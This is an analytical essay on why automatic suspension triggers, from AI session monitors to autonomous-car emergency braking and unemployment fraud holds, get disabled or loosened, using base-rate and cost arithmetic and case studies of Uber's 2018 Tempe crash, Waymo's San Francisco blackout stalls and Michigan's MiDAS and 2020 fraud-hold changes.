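# Why automatic suspension triggers for deployed AI get disabled, loosened or ignored

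## What an automatic suspension trigger is and why most of its alarms are false

An automatic suspension trigger is a rule that stops, holds or restricts a system, or a single transaction within it, when a measured signal crosses a set level. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall far enough in a day. Banks hold payments that resemble money laundering, and companies that run AI chat services cut off conversations that their software scores as dangerous. A tripwire is a trigger set off by signs of severe danger from an AI system, or a promise to stop if such signs appear. Several AI developers have made such promises.

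Organisations that install a trigger often later switch it off, set it to act less often, or ignore it. This can be a mistake or the right decision. Judging which takes some arithmetic about rare events, because even a very accurate trigger for a rare harm will usually stop far more harmless cases than harmful ones.

### The parts of a trigger and the ways it weakens

Suppose a company rents out an AI agent that can operate a web browser, and a few customers use it to break into other people's accounts. The company installs a trigger, which has five parts.

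- The signal is what the trigger measures. A second program reads each session and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to account theft.
- The threshold is the level of the signal at which the trigger acts, say a score of 80.
- The action is what happens next. Here the company's software freezes the session.
- The reset rule settles who may restart the system after a stop, and on what evidence. In this company an employee has to read the session and find nothing wrong.
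- The owner is the person or body with the power to change the other four parts, or to switch the whole thing off.

A trigger with a good signal and a sensible threshold can still fail because of its reset rule or its owner. If the reset rule isn't written in advance, staff will improvise one while customers wait. If the owner is also the manager responsible for sales, every stop counts against the owner's results.

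The action can be a hard stop or a soft stop. A hard stop, such as freezing the session, takes effect without anyone's consent. A soft stop warns a person, who may choose to continue. For example, the software shows an employee the score and gives them the option to let the session run. An override is a decision to continue past a single alarm.

People weaken triggers in three ways. They can disable a trigger, either permanently or through a bypass that switches it off for a period or for a class of cases, such as large corporate customers. The owner can leave it on but loosen it so that it acts less often or less firmly, for example by raising the threshold from 80 to 95, turning a hard stop into a soft one, or letting customers reset their own sessions. Staff can also ignore a trigger that fires as designed, by leaving the alarm unread or overriding it without looking. An override after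 a proper look doesn't mean the trigger has weakened, since a soft stop exists to allow that.

Nobody can ignore a hard stop when it takes effect, so people who object to it tend to push for loosening the threshold or turning the trigger off, and those decisions usually leave some record. A soft stop can lose all its effect without any change to its settings, because people can simply ignore it.

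### How rare events produce false alarms

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is an attempted theft. This is the base rate, the share of harmful sessions among all those the trigger checks. The trigger's detection rate is 95%, meaning it fires on 95 of every 100 harmful sessions. Its false-positive rate is 1%, meaning it fires on 1 of every 100 harmless sessions.

Suppose the trigger checks a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of those, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1 in 106 of the 10,094 alarms is real. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 841 hours.

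The share of alarms that are real is the trigger's precision. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of all sessions, a share *b* × *d* are harmful and set off the trigger, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are harmless and set it off too. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

```
precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)
```

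This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for calculating the probability of a cause from the evidence. Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matters.

| Per million sessions | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 1 in 10,000, detection 95%, false positives 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Same, but detection 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| Same as first row, but false positives 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
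| Same as first row, but false positives 0.01% | 95 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |
| Same as first row, but base rate 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |

Catching every real problem would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of a hundred would make about half of them real, because the false-positive rate would then roughly equal the base rate. Matthews (2025) gives a similar rule of thumb: if a test's error rates are higher than the base rate of what it tests for, a positive result is more likely wrong than right.

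The company cannot reach the fourth row just by moving the threshold. A stricter threshold removes false alarms but also misses more thefts, so detection falls below 95%. Cutting false positives a hundredfold without lowering detection requires a better signal, which may be expensive or may not exist.

The best-known application of this arithmetic to automatic alarms comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the network's security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2%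 of alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these figures rather than measuring them. But he also compared published test results with the required rate, and several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers produce more harmless records, and he saw no reason to think intrusions would increase as fast.

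The same arithmetic applies outside computing. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive warning device with a low false-positive rate will give mostly false alarms.

Designers and buyers keep being surprised by how many alarms are false, partly because two different probabilities sound alike. "The trigger fires on 95% of thefts" is easily heard as "95% of the sessions it stops are thefts", when the true figure is under 1%. Psychologists have known about this confusion for a long time. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) examined the tests that clinicians used to sort patients. They noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the two figures as one, according to *Equating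 Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993). They also complained that publications on such tests "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers couldn't judge whether a test was useful. Professionals still make this mistake. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found base-rate neglect, in varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios.

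False alarms also make people less responsive to warnings. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause. They traced many false alarms to designers who had balanced false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described operators who respond slowly or not at all to warnings that are often false. Axelsson thought that a security officer would learn to ignore a detector with low precision even if it raised few enough alarms to check them all. He admitted that nobody had tested this in computer security and relied on studies of industrial plants. As he read those studies, operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Later experiments, including some in hospitals, have tested the effect more directly.

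When the trigger raises no alarm, the session is almost certainly harmless, whether or not the trigger works. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In the example, 5 of the 989,906 sessions that pass without an alarm are thefts, so 99.9995% are harmless. With the trigger off, 99.99% of all sessions would still be harmless. It is therefore very hard to tell whether the trigger works by glancing at ordinary traffic.

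### When a stop is worth its cost

Meehl and Rosen proposed that a useful test should produce more correct decisions than a person could make from the base rate alone. The company's trigger fails that standard badly. A policy of never stopping anyone would produce 100 mistakes in a million sessions, one for each theft. The trigger produces 10,004 mistakes, of which 9,999 are false stops and 5 are missed thefts.

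Counting mistakes only makes sense if they are about equally bad, and a frozen session and an emptied bank account are not. So the decision has to weigh them. Let *p* be the probability that a session is harmful, given its score. Let C_fp be the cost of a false stop and C_miss the cost of a miss. Stopping the session is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. Letting it run has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

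```
p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fp
```

and, rearranged, this gives the cost rule:

```
stop when p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)
```

The rule assumes that a correct stop prevents all of the harm and causes no losses of its own. If stops usually come too late to prevent more than half of the damage, C_miss should be halved. The calculation should also include harm to other people, such as a customer who loses a day's work to a false stop or a stranger whose savings disappear.

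| Cost of a false stop | Cost of a miss | Stop when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | 50% |
| $20 | $1,980 | 1% |
| $20 | $19,980 | 0.1% |
| $220 | $1,980 | 10% |
| $1,980 | $20 | 99% |

If a missed harm and a false stop are equally bad, the trigger should act only when harm is more likely than not. That threshold should be lower when misses do more damage than false stops, and higher when false stops do more. Doctors make the same choice when they decide which test result counts as abnormal. *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician* (1990) describes the cut-off as a way to pick the lesser of two evils, missed diagnoses or unnecessary treatment.

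A trigger can therefore be well worth having even if 105 of every 106 alarms are false. If a false stop costs $20 and a theft costs $10,000, the trigger is worth using as long as more than about 0.2% of its alarms are real. At the company, 0.94% are. Over a million sessions, the thefts would cost $1,000,000 with no trigger. With the trigger, 9,999 false stops cost about $200,000 and the 5 missed thefts cost $50,000, or about $250,000 in total. Low precision is a poor argument for switching a trigger off without an estimate of both costs.

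The same rule can support loosening. Precision is an average over all alarms, and those near the threshold are normally the least likely to be real. Suppose that 1,094 of the 10,094 alarms have scores above 95 and contain 80 of the thefts, while the other 9,000, scoring between 80 and 95, contain only 15. In the lower band 1 alarm in 600 is real, or 0.17%, which is below the bar. Raising the threshold to 95 would let through 15 more thefts, costing $150,000, but would avoid 8,985 false stops that cost the company and its customers about $180,000. The owner would be right to raise it, for a net saving of roughly $30,000. This conclusion depends on knowing that the lower band contained 15 thefts and not 50, and on a fair estimate of what each theft costs.

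### Why an organisation may get the costs wrong

The company learns about false stops because customers complain, often within the hour, and some of those customers may have large contracts. It gets no such report when the trigger prevents a theft, because there is no victim. It has only a frozen session, and in many cases no proof that a theft would have happened.

Suppose that for this reason the managers count a theft at $1,000, a tenth of its true cost, but count false stops in full. The share of alarms that must be real to justify the trigger then rises from 0.2% to about 2%, and the trigger's share is only 0.94%. On their figures, the trigger costs $205,000 per million sessions and doing without it costs $100,000, so they switch it off to save $105,000. This actually loses $750,000 per million sessions. The managers weren't reckless and their arithmetic was right, but they undervalued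 the cost of a theft.

A company can also reach the same wrong figure when the theft is perfectly visible, because the loss may fall on someone who is not a customer and never enter the company's accounts. Better measurement helps with hidden losses, but it takes liability or regulation to make the company bear losses that fall on outsiders.

Research on industrial accidents gives some support to the idea that safeguards erode when their benefits are unseen. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push away from the first boundary, and workers, looking for the least effort, drift away from the second. People try small variations in how they do their jobs and the cheaper and easier ones survive, so the whole organisation moves toward an accident without anyone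 choosing it.

Rasmussen argued that nobody notices because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so breaching one "has no immediate, visible effect" while the others hold. An AI company that disables its trigger may see no change for months if the victims' banks are catching most of the thefts. The banks, under the same commercial pressure, may then relax their own checks. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to this sort of pattern. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each cut costs locally, and none of them could see how the others' decisions had reduced the safety margin. He thought safety campaigns could counter this pressure, but only while somebody kept them going. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

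In Rasmussen's account, behaviour drifts while beliefs about the danger can stay as they were. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process in which the beliefs themselves shift. In what she called the normalization of deviance, an organisation comes to accept as normal a warning sign that it once treated as a departure from safe performance. Her main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas got past the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, and Vaughan explains in *System Effects* how they came to discount the warnings. Some were mixed, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because they came from conditions so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually damage became so frequent that engineers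 took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each safe return strengthened that belief.

On the eve of the launch, the engineers proposed something close to a threshold. They advised against flying below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Vaughan searched the archives expecting to find managers who broke the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedure for deciding. NASA did ground the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it put the schedule ahead of ambiguous, recurring problems.

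Her account is also relevant to owners. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing, a kind of damage the agency had also grown used to.

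Rasmussen and Vaughan both start from disasters, which is a weakness. An organisation that drifted for twenty years without an accident, or that relaxed a safeguard because it was useless, would probably not be investigated, so neither of them can say how often a loosened safeguard ends in harm. The shuttle's launch review also wasn't an automatic trigger, since people made the decision each time.

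The idea that organisations weaken triggers because they see the false stops but not the prevented harms is a hypothesis that actual cases can support or undermine. It predicts that triggers weaken soon after complaints, that the people who weaken them have rarely measured what the triggers were catching, and that the threshold tightens again once a harm becomes public. A company that had good estimates of both costs and loosened its trigger anyway would be evidence against the hypothesis, particularly if the losses fell on outsiders. A trigger that survived for decades while its benefits stayed invisible would be even harder to explain. In some cases, the trigger may simply have stopped too many harmless people for the harm it prevented, and loosening it may have been the right decision.

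## Uber's test car and its suppressed emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Automatic emergency braking is a simple suspension trigger, with a predicted collision as the signal and a hard stop as the action. The car had two such triggers, one installed by Volvo and one in Uber's software. Uber had switched off Volvo's during automated driving and restricted its own so tightly that the car made no emergency stop.

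### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
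| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
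| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to calculate her speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a braking trigger that relied on its predictions couldn't have acted sooner.

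### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. It did the same if the required jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, exceeded 5 metres per second cubed. In either case, the software went through three steps.

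1. It held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for a way round it. The operator could take over, but got no alert.
2. If the hazard was still there, the software calculated whether braking within both limits would now prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

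The car therefore did the least in the worst emergencies. Herzberg's case was one of these, because stopping in time would have required harder braking than the limits allowed.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms would have made the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Braking hard on an open road is dangerous because the car may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB didn't say whether needless braking had played any part. It accepted that a short suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but criticised Uber for combining it with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

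That refusal is harder to defend, because a hazard that is still there after a second of checking is more likely to be real than one that has just appeared. The cost rule therefore favors braking more strongly after the check, but Uber's software responded more weakly.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the limits' effect. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared throughout would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, but under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that level from zero. Removing only the one-second delay imposed by action suppression would therefore have helped only a little, and the car would probably still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more.

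Volvo's own system, called City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake for them. It was active when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's software took over. Both companies gave technical reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module couldn't choose between conflicting commands. City Safety wasn't switched off because of false alarms or complaints, so this part of the case doesn't support the idea that organisations weaken triggers because they see only the false stops.

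Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo's system. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also drove a standard XC90 on a closed track towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

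### Why the operator did not stop the car

With both triggers out of action, the car relied on its operator to avoid a crash. Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about a second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

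According to the NTSB, the car alerted its driver only after the one-second suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, which is too late for anyone to respond. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reported that the alert came during that second.

The NTSB called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom goes wrong. It cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber was relying on its operators to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened and then act within a few seconds, which people do badly.

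Uber had also made operators' lapses more likely and harder to catch. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking Uber's phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

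### What Uber changed and what the NTSB concluded

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, after reversing nearly all of these decisions. It removed action suppression by shortening the delay in stages and checking the effect of each. The software now braked hard even when this could only make a collision less severe, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so that City Safety could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds.

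Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. This is the best evidence on whether the original worry was justified, but it comes from slow driving on a short loop and may not hold at 45 mph. Uber had also changed how the software made predictions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. The improved software had reduced the need to choose between false stops and missed hazards.

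Uber also changed who was responsible for safety. Before the crash, the head of operations was also the safety manager, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars on the road and for deciding whether they should be there. Afterwards, Uber created a safety department independent of the teams that developed and tested the software, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing.

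The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB found that the braking design increased the risk, but did not include it in the statement of probable cause.

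The NTSB's six recommendations concerned oversight and safety management, not how a test car should brake. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles, to make developers submit safety reports and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application before testing, including a plan for inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It also asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building its safety management system.

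### When cautious cars block the road

A car that stops too readily can also put people in danger. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would suspend its trip at the junction until a remote worker confirmed that it was safe to go.

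The rule worked while requests arrived a few at a time. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. For example, if a team could answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrived, the queue would grow by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars would be waiting, and the next car to join would wait about seven and a half minutes for an answer. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

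At first Waymo would not tell California's regulators how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported to them that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all of them at dark signals. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Requests began to overwhelm Waymo's remote staff at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55.

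The city's transport planners described more serious effects. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a March 2026 hearing, says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The account also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is hard to reconcile with 829 vehicles and probably counts each stop as a separate car.

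These stops were so disruptive because they happened together. On a normal day, a robotaxi that pauses delays the drivers behind it by a minute or two. In a blackout, the cars pause at the same time, on already jammed roads, while emergency crews are trying to get through. Each false stop therefore does more harm just when false stops are most common, and an average over ordinary days would not show this. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

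Waymo loosened the trigger within days. It said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early on and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and cross dark junctions more decisively. It also added an alarm that alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can step in sooner.

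This was probably the right decision, because the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals and the stalled cars had caused harm. It also fits the prediction that triggers weaken soon after complaints. Confirming that the change was safe would require knowing how often a remote worker had told a car not to go. Neither Waymo's public explanation nor its answer to the regulators about the outage includes that number.

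### A braking standard that tests for false alarms

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the US regulator NHTSA issued in 2024, addresses both kinds of error in ordinary cars. It requires nearly all new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that works at up to 90 mph for other vehicles and up to 45 mph for pedestrians. In the main tests, the car must avoid touching a stopped, slowing or slower-moving vehicle ahead, or a pedestrian dummy that is crossing the road, standing in it or walking along it.

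4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a guide from a test-equipment supplier, describes two further tests that check that the car doesn't brake when it shouldn't. In one, the car drives over a steel plate flat in its lane, and in the other it drives between two stationary vehicles on either side of its path. These tests rule out two known mistakes, but they can't establish a false-positive rate. A car could pass both and still brake for nothing once every few thousand miles, far more often than most drivers face a real emergency.

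According to SEMA, a trade association for companies that make car parts and accessories, the standard forbids deactivating the braking system except in very limited law enforcement circumstances. Drivers who find the braking annoying will have no lawful off switch, so manufacturers will face pressure to reduce false alarms and NHTSA will face pressure to relax the standard.

Some of that pressure has reached NHTSA. Carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month while the government reviews the rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA said current systems still have difficulty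 avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, and it asked the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers everyone on the road (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Most new cars will have some form of automatic braking in the meantime. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) reported in December 2026 that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The delay would postpone the tougher tests, including those at high speed and for pedestrians in the dark.

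## Michigan and California switch off benefit-fraud holds in 2020

Unemployment agencies hold back payments on claims that look fraudulent. When the COVID-19 pandemic put millions of people out of work in the spring of 2020, Michigan and California weakened these holds to pay claimants faster, and both states paid billions of dollars to fraudsters. Only part of that loss came from the weakened holds. Michigan had also recently made the opposite mistake, when a fraud trigger led it to accuse thousands of innocent people.

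### MiDAS, a trigger that accused too many people

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide many fraud cases by itself. According to the agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), when MiDAS received conflicting information about a claim, it could stop payment, send a questionnaire, and demand repayment with a penalty. The state collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

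The state first reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and found that 93% of the automated fraud findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count, covering 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator. In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 cases, including repeat cases against the same person, and the state refunded $20.8 million.

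About 15% of the fully automated fraud findings were therefore correct, compared with 56% of those involving an investigator, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. This suggests that MiDAS was better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. It punished people for lying on the basis of discrepancies in the records, which can come from honest mistakes.

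The trigger also brought in money. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the penalties and interest in a state fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The people accused bore the cost of false alarms, so the state had little financial reason to look for errors.

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer issue fraud findings and gave every case to trained staff. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement of a class action over the false accusations, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people were due to share it (STPP, a public policy programme at the University of Michigan, 2024).

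### How Michigan loosened its holds

By 2020 a new claim in Michigan had to pass several checks before the agency paid it. The former employer had 10 business days to dispute the claim. Software called Fraud Manager tested it against six main criteria, and other checks compared the claimant's details with driving licence and Social Security records. If a check flagged an identity problem, the agency held the claim until the claimant sent in documents and an employee reviewed them.

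Between March and June the agency weakened nearly all of this. The consulting firm Deloitte reconstructed the changes in a review published by the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020), which oversees the agency.

| Safeguard | How the agency weakened it in 2020 | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| 10-day hold for employers | Removed it between 18 and 31 March | 24 September |
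| Investigations unit of 76 people | Moved them to other work, such as answering phones, from 30 March | Partly on 22 May |
| Fraud Manager screening before payment | Paid some claims before screening, from 31 March or 5 April | 19 May |
| Proof of identity by document | Accepted answers over the phone from 11 April | 28 July |
| Six Fraud Manager criteria | Switched off all but one from 13 April | 22 May to 29 June |
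| Driving licence cross-match | Switched it off by 24 April | Still off in late October |

The agency dropped the 10-day hold because many employers had closed their offices and couldn't be reached. But the hold had also, without anyone planning it, guaranteed that Fraud Manager, which ran in the evening, would finish long before any money went out. Staff didn't notice until mid-May that, without the hold, someone could file a claim, certify that they were unemployed and have the payment approved on the same day, before the evening screening.

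Deloitte dates this gap from 31 March, when the hold ended, and describes it as an accidental result of the policy changes. In its cover letter, the department dates it from 5 April and blames a sequencing error by a system developer. The later date is probably when a second change took effect, which let people backdate their claims further.

The driving licence check wrongly flagged people who had an out-of-state licence, mistyped a number or changed their name on marriage, so the agency turned it off and automatically cleared the claims it had stopped. A coding error caused the software to also release claims held because of other, more reliable signals, including mismatched Social Security records.

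The Fraud Manager criterion that stayed on checked for suspicious bank routing numbers, and staff considered it the most important filter. They thought paying people quickly outweighed the benefit of the other five criteria. Deloitte reports no estimate of how much fraud those five had been catching.

Deloitte's interviewees also disagreed about who had the final say over changes to these triggers. Agency policy required an approval form for each system change, but Deloitte couldn't find one for 9 of the 18 changes it examined. On 3 April the head of internal controls emailed colleagues that the agency was relaxing requirements so it could pay people quickly, and that its director had reportedly said fraud prevention was not a high priority. The director denied saying this. The administrators who shared the internal controls head's concern decided not to take it to the department.

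### Why the agency was in such a hurry

Michigan's unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in February to 24% in April. At the peak, the agency received over 388,000 claims in a week, compared with about 5,000 before the pandemic and a previous record of 77,000, according to State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021). The agency took on more than 1,800 contractors for its call centre and moved its investigators to help with the rush, so it did not promptly investigate the alarms that Fraud Manager did raise.

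Congress had meanwhile made fraud more profitable. A new federal programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered self-employed people and others outside the normal system, and let them certify their own eligibility. Every claimant received an extra $600 a week, and claims could be backdated to February. The largest possible first payment rose from $1,448 to more than $19,000, so a missed fraud could cost about thirteen times as much just as the agency was removing its checks. Delays also did more harm to people who had suddenly lost their income.

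In May, a woman reported that someone had claimed benefits in her name, the US Secret Service warned states about a fraud ring, and staff found six suspicious claims paid to the same bank account. On 19 May the agency stopped all payments for the day and went back to screening claims before paying them. It later estimated that it might have paid $1.5 billion in higher-risk claims without screening them.

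The agency then stopped more claims than it could review. That month it halted payment on 340,000 claims it had been paying and 300,000 it had not yet paid, because it had trouble verifying the claimants' identities. At the normal pace, staff would have needed at least twelve months to review them all. On 4 June, 20 state representatives asked the governor to replace the agency's leaders, complaining that people had been promised an answer within a week and were now waiting up to four weeks.

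### Was it right to clear claims with a 7 to 8% fraud rate?

On 22 June the agency began to clear some of this backlog automatically. It had estimated the fraud rates for different kinds of identity problem, and it released claims in categories where the rate was 7 to 8%. By comparison, fraud makes up about 3% of benefit payments nationally in a normal year, according to testimony cited by the department.

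A category with an 8% fraud rate has 11.5 genuine claims for every fraudulent one, and a category with a 7% rate has about 13.3. By the rule in the first section, releasing the claims was therefore right if paying a fraudster did less than 11.5 times as much harm as holding up a genuine claimant, and wrong if it did more than 13.3 times as much.

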